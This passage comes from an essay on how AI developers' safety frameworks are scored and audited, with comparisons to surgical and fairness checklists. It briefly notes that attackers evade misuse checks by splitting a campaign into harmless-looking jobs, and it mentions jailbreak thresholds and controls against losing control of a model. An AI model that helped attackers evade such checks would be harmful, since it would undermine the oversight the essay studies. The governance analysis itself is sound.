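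Governments or outside researchers could estimate some of what is missing by comparing independent lists of cases. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases of misuse, outside investigators find ten, and four are on both lists. The developer has found four of the outsiders' ten cases, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all cases, the total would be about 100. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every case is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true of AI misuse, because careful attackers avoid both kinds of investigator, so the real total would probably be higher than the estimate.

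Better threat reports would at least make the known cases usable. For each case, a developer could state the model version, its rating at launch, the safeguard that should have stopped the misuse and how the developer found the case. It could share the most sensitive details with a government testing institute and publish the rest. A's maker could start with a private log of the same four facts, and require B's maker to report any misuse of B that resembles what A does.

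## Outside reviews of the frameworks, and checklists in other fields

Records of misuse are too patchy to show which companies' reviews work, so outside reviewers mostly grade the companies' written policies and published test reports.

### Scores for written policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the policies of 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

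The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A policy that doesn't mention a criterion gets 0% for it, one that covers it moderately well gets 50%, and wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the policies first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

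Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion from the other policies would get 54%, three times the median.

Some of the lowest scores matter directly for a dual-use checklist. Nine of the 12 companies got 0% for looking for risks outside their existing categories, and the other three got no more than 10%. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. All 12 got 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

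The ranking depends on how much weight governance gets. Without the governance criteria, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42, an Emirati company, would drop from third place to fifth. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the result doesn't reflect the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

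The companies don't seem to have replied publicly to these scores. SaferAI's researchers worry that clauses letting a company relax its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones could lower standards across the industry. They also cite the closest thing to an industry reply, an argument by the industry's Frontier Model Forum that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue anyway. Both could be right, in which case the remedy is a rule that applies to all the companies.

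### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Besides policies, the index covers topics such as test practices, whistleblowing and harms that have already happened. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

No company in the Index got more than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade is a C in the Index's table but a C+ in its text, so a difference of a third of a grade doesn't mean much.

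| Company | SaferAI's overall score | Average without governance | Index grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 20% | Not covered |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |

The two rankings aren't quite independent confirmation of each other. The Future of Life Institute's own panel graded the frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Any passage that SaferAI's researchers missed could easily be missing from both rankings.

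The panel's criticisms are more useful than its grades. It found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some outside testers receive money from the developer. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The panel wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It also says no company ran an uplift trial on the flagship models under review. Anthropic had reported a small trial for Mythos Preview in April, so this finding seems to depend on which model counts as the flagship.

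Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI weakened their earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

Companies could give their side in a survey before the grading. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. xAI didn't, for the first time since the first edition. The institute can't verify the answers and has to assume that official reports are true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the Index doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

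The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) rates governments rather than companies. It compares how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses, and equally few had them for controlling risky deployments. Most were also weak at verifying compliance, so outsiders have few official checks to rely on when they judge a company.

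### Text, compliance and prevented harm

Suppose the maker of Product A writes, "We will confirm that every customer has the right to test the code." A reviewer who scores the text would rate this promise highly. An auditor who checked 100 uploads might find that staff had skipped the check for 12 of them. Neither the score nor the audit would measure how many break-ins the check had prevented.

| Review | Question | Evidence needed | What a good result leaves open |
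|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the text | What has the company promised? | Published policy | Whether staff keep the promise |
| Checking compliance | Did staff do what the policy requires? | Internal files, test logs, interviews | Whether the policy requires enough |
| Measuring prevented harm | Did fewer attacks succeed than would have without the review? | Incidents, plus a fair comparison | Harm that nobody found |

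The same company can do badly in one of these reviews and well in another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on how far they carried out their promises to the US government. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. The study compares each company with its own promises, so a company that promised very little could get a perfect score. OpenAI's 83% is therefore consistent with its 33% from SaferAI, which compares the company's policy with an ideal.

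xAI shows how this can happen. According to SaferAI's researchers, a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, from August 2025, left them out. An auditor who used only the final text would have had no threshold to check. The new version also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications. Scoring successive texts is a good way to catch changes like these.

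Compliance is harder to check from outside, even where the law requires it. California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to find violations. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on what OpenAI had published. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the requirement in the safety report released with the model. In that report, OpenAI describes the High cyber rating as a precaution and says it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Outsiders could therefore argue about what the rule meant, but they couldn't inspect the safeguards themselves.

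*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors get deep, secure access to non-public information, so that companies no longer grade "their own homework". The auditors under the White House Accord could do this if the companies give them that access. Readers of their reports would also need to know who the auditors are. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most existing evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

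Strict rules can also put pressure on the people who apply them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. This is a serious argument against thresholds that stop a launch automatically, and also an argument for having someone outside the company rate the model.

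### What system cards leave out

Nobody seems to have published a full audit of whether system cards contain the evidence that each company's own framework requires. The closest study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, an outside standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

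STREAM covers, for example, which version of the model the testers used, whether safeguards were on, how human experts did on the same test, and what result would rule a danger out. The stated goal of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is that only "genuinely informative reporting" should meet the standard. Developers may omit sensitive details without losing credit if an independent party confirms having seen them.

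For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled their differences with the third. Even the best-documented tests had large gaps. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. No report included a sample question or a clear description of the evidence that would prove its conclusions wrong.

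These omissions can change how a reader interprets a score. OpenAI used an easier format of a virology test, with one correct answer per question, and reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When the test's creators used their harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the rest, though the experts faced a harder format on at least one test.

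The companies' safety teams saw the assessments before publication and could object, a step that other scorecards should copy. One of the analysts, McCaslin, also helped write STREAM, so it would be worthwhile for someone else to repeat the study. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and the study covers only written tests in biology and chemistry. A similar audit of cyber tests would be more useful to A's maker.

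### Two large studies of surgical checklists

Scorecards don't measure whether filling in a checklist makes anyone safer. The evidence on checklists is much better in surgery, because hospitals do the same operations many times and count deaths within weeks.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies, and they count the sponges and instruments.

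Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in 2009. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. *Surgical checklists* reports these as relative falls of 47% and 36%. Britain and Canada then made such checklists compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

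Urbach and colleagues reported a far larger study from Ontario in 2014. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths.

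Part of the explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Deaths in the 2009 study fell by about seven per 1,000 operations. Ontario had only about seven deaths per 1,000 to start with, so the same absolute fall would have required preventing nearly all of them. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, from a hospital in Chile where the odds of death fell by almost 30%, suggests that a checklist reveals which hospitals haven't yet reached high standards.

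Staff in Ontario may also have used the list differently from staff in the eight hospitals, where the study's organisers helped to introduce it. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used theirs, and they reported nearly perfect compliance. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued at the time that many teams probably hadn't really used it. Ticking a box is easier than finding the courage to stop a senior surgeon and ask a question. In Colorado, researchers who observed surgical teams found poor compliance, which varied between specialties.

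The original result may also have overstated the benefit. Neither study had a control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have lowered the death rate, and the teams in the 2009 study knew researchers were watching them.

### Later evidence from surgery

Some of the best later evidence comes from Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of all Scotland's acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, which linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. The death rate was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist was introduced, by 0.069 points a year during its introduction, and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Death rates did not improve in the same way among patients who didn't have surgery, which makes a general rise in hospital standards a less likely explanation.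 However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so the fall can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

Results elsewhere vary. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23.3% and an Italian study that found 27% fewer deaths within 90 days of surgery but no difference within 30 days. At the Brazilian heart hospital it describes, use of an adapted checklist was associated with 62% lower mortality. Some of that difference could arise because teams skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die anyway.

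*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies. In one study of 6,935 American patients, the death rate barely changed, from 0.9% before the checklist to 1.0% after, but infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. The researchers compared infections in seven specialties. Even if the checklist did nothing, seven independent comparisons would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result, so the colorectal result needs to be replicated.

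Together, the studies suggest that checklists probably save lives where avoidable mistakes are common and staff actually use the list. They don't support a single figure for how much checklists help.

### Fairness checklists for AI teams

The best-known study of checklists among AI developers concerns fairness. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues interviewed 48 practitioners from technology companies, asked them to criticise a draft checklist and revised it with their help.

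Many participants said that work on fairness depended on a few committed individuals, who raised problems in their own time and sometimes lost standing with colleagues for it. They thought a checklist could give these people official backing and turn ad hoc efforts into a normal part of the job.

Participants also saw that teams under pressure to ship might treat a checklist as a formality, and that yes-or-no questions could make a difficult judgement look settled. They preferred discussion prompts that were adapted to each product and built into their teams' existing reviews, rather than a separate form that arrived just before launch, when changes were expensive.

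This study recorded what practitioners expected and wanted, not whether products became fairer. Its participants had agreed to help design a checklist, so they were probably keener on the idea than their colleagues. Still, the worry about box-ticking fits what may have happened in Ontario. A safety engineer who has to question a launch date is in much the same position as a nurse who has to question a surgeon.

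### How far the comparison goes

A surgical checklist guards against mistakes that surgeons have known about for decades, such as leaving a sponge in a patient. Attackers, unlike surgical mistakes, adapt to avoid checks. The group behind GTG-1002, for example, split its campaign into harmless-looking jobs. A fixed list of forbidden requests becomes less useful as attackers learn what is on it, and it may not include the most dangerous misuse.

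Serious misuse is also too rare to count in the same way. Suppose 2% of launches led to a serious attack within a year, and a good checklist cut this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 launches with the checklist and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The industry will not launch that many frontier models soon enough for the study to be useful, and the models would change long before it ended. SaferAI's researchers add that aviation and similar industries improved by learning from accidents, while some AI harms could be too large or irreversible for that.

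The surgical results therefore can't support a claim that a dual-use checklist prevents some percentage of attacks. They are more relevant to the parts of the form that guard against ordinary omissions, such as whether the team tested the version it plans to sell, whether someone searched the test logs for contact with outside systems, and whether the chief executive read the dissent. These mistakes are known in advance and don't adapt, so a short fixed list suits them. Questions about safeguards need testers who didn't write the form to try new attacks each time.

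The timing of surgical checklists and the conversation they require would probably work for AI products too. A surgical team stops while it can still change course. An AI developer could stop before it gives an agent a network connection, before sign-off and before each large expansion of access. The people who ran the tests should be in the room and answer aloud, because nobody gets a chance to object when a form moves from inbox to inbox.

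Ontario's experience is a reason not to judge a checklist by how often staff complete it. A company that reports 100% completion has shown only that its employees filled in the forms. An outsider could instead sit in on a few reviews, or pick ten finished files at random and check the evidence for every answer.

Developers can also test a checklist without waiting for an attack. A's maker could prepare a launch file with ten planted mistakes, such as a test of the wrong model version, an expired export classification and a missing emergency contact. It could then randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the checklist and count how many mistakes each group finds. This would take days and cost very little. It would measure only whether the checklist catches known omissions, but surgical checklists seem to have succeeded at that job.
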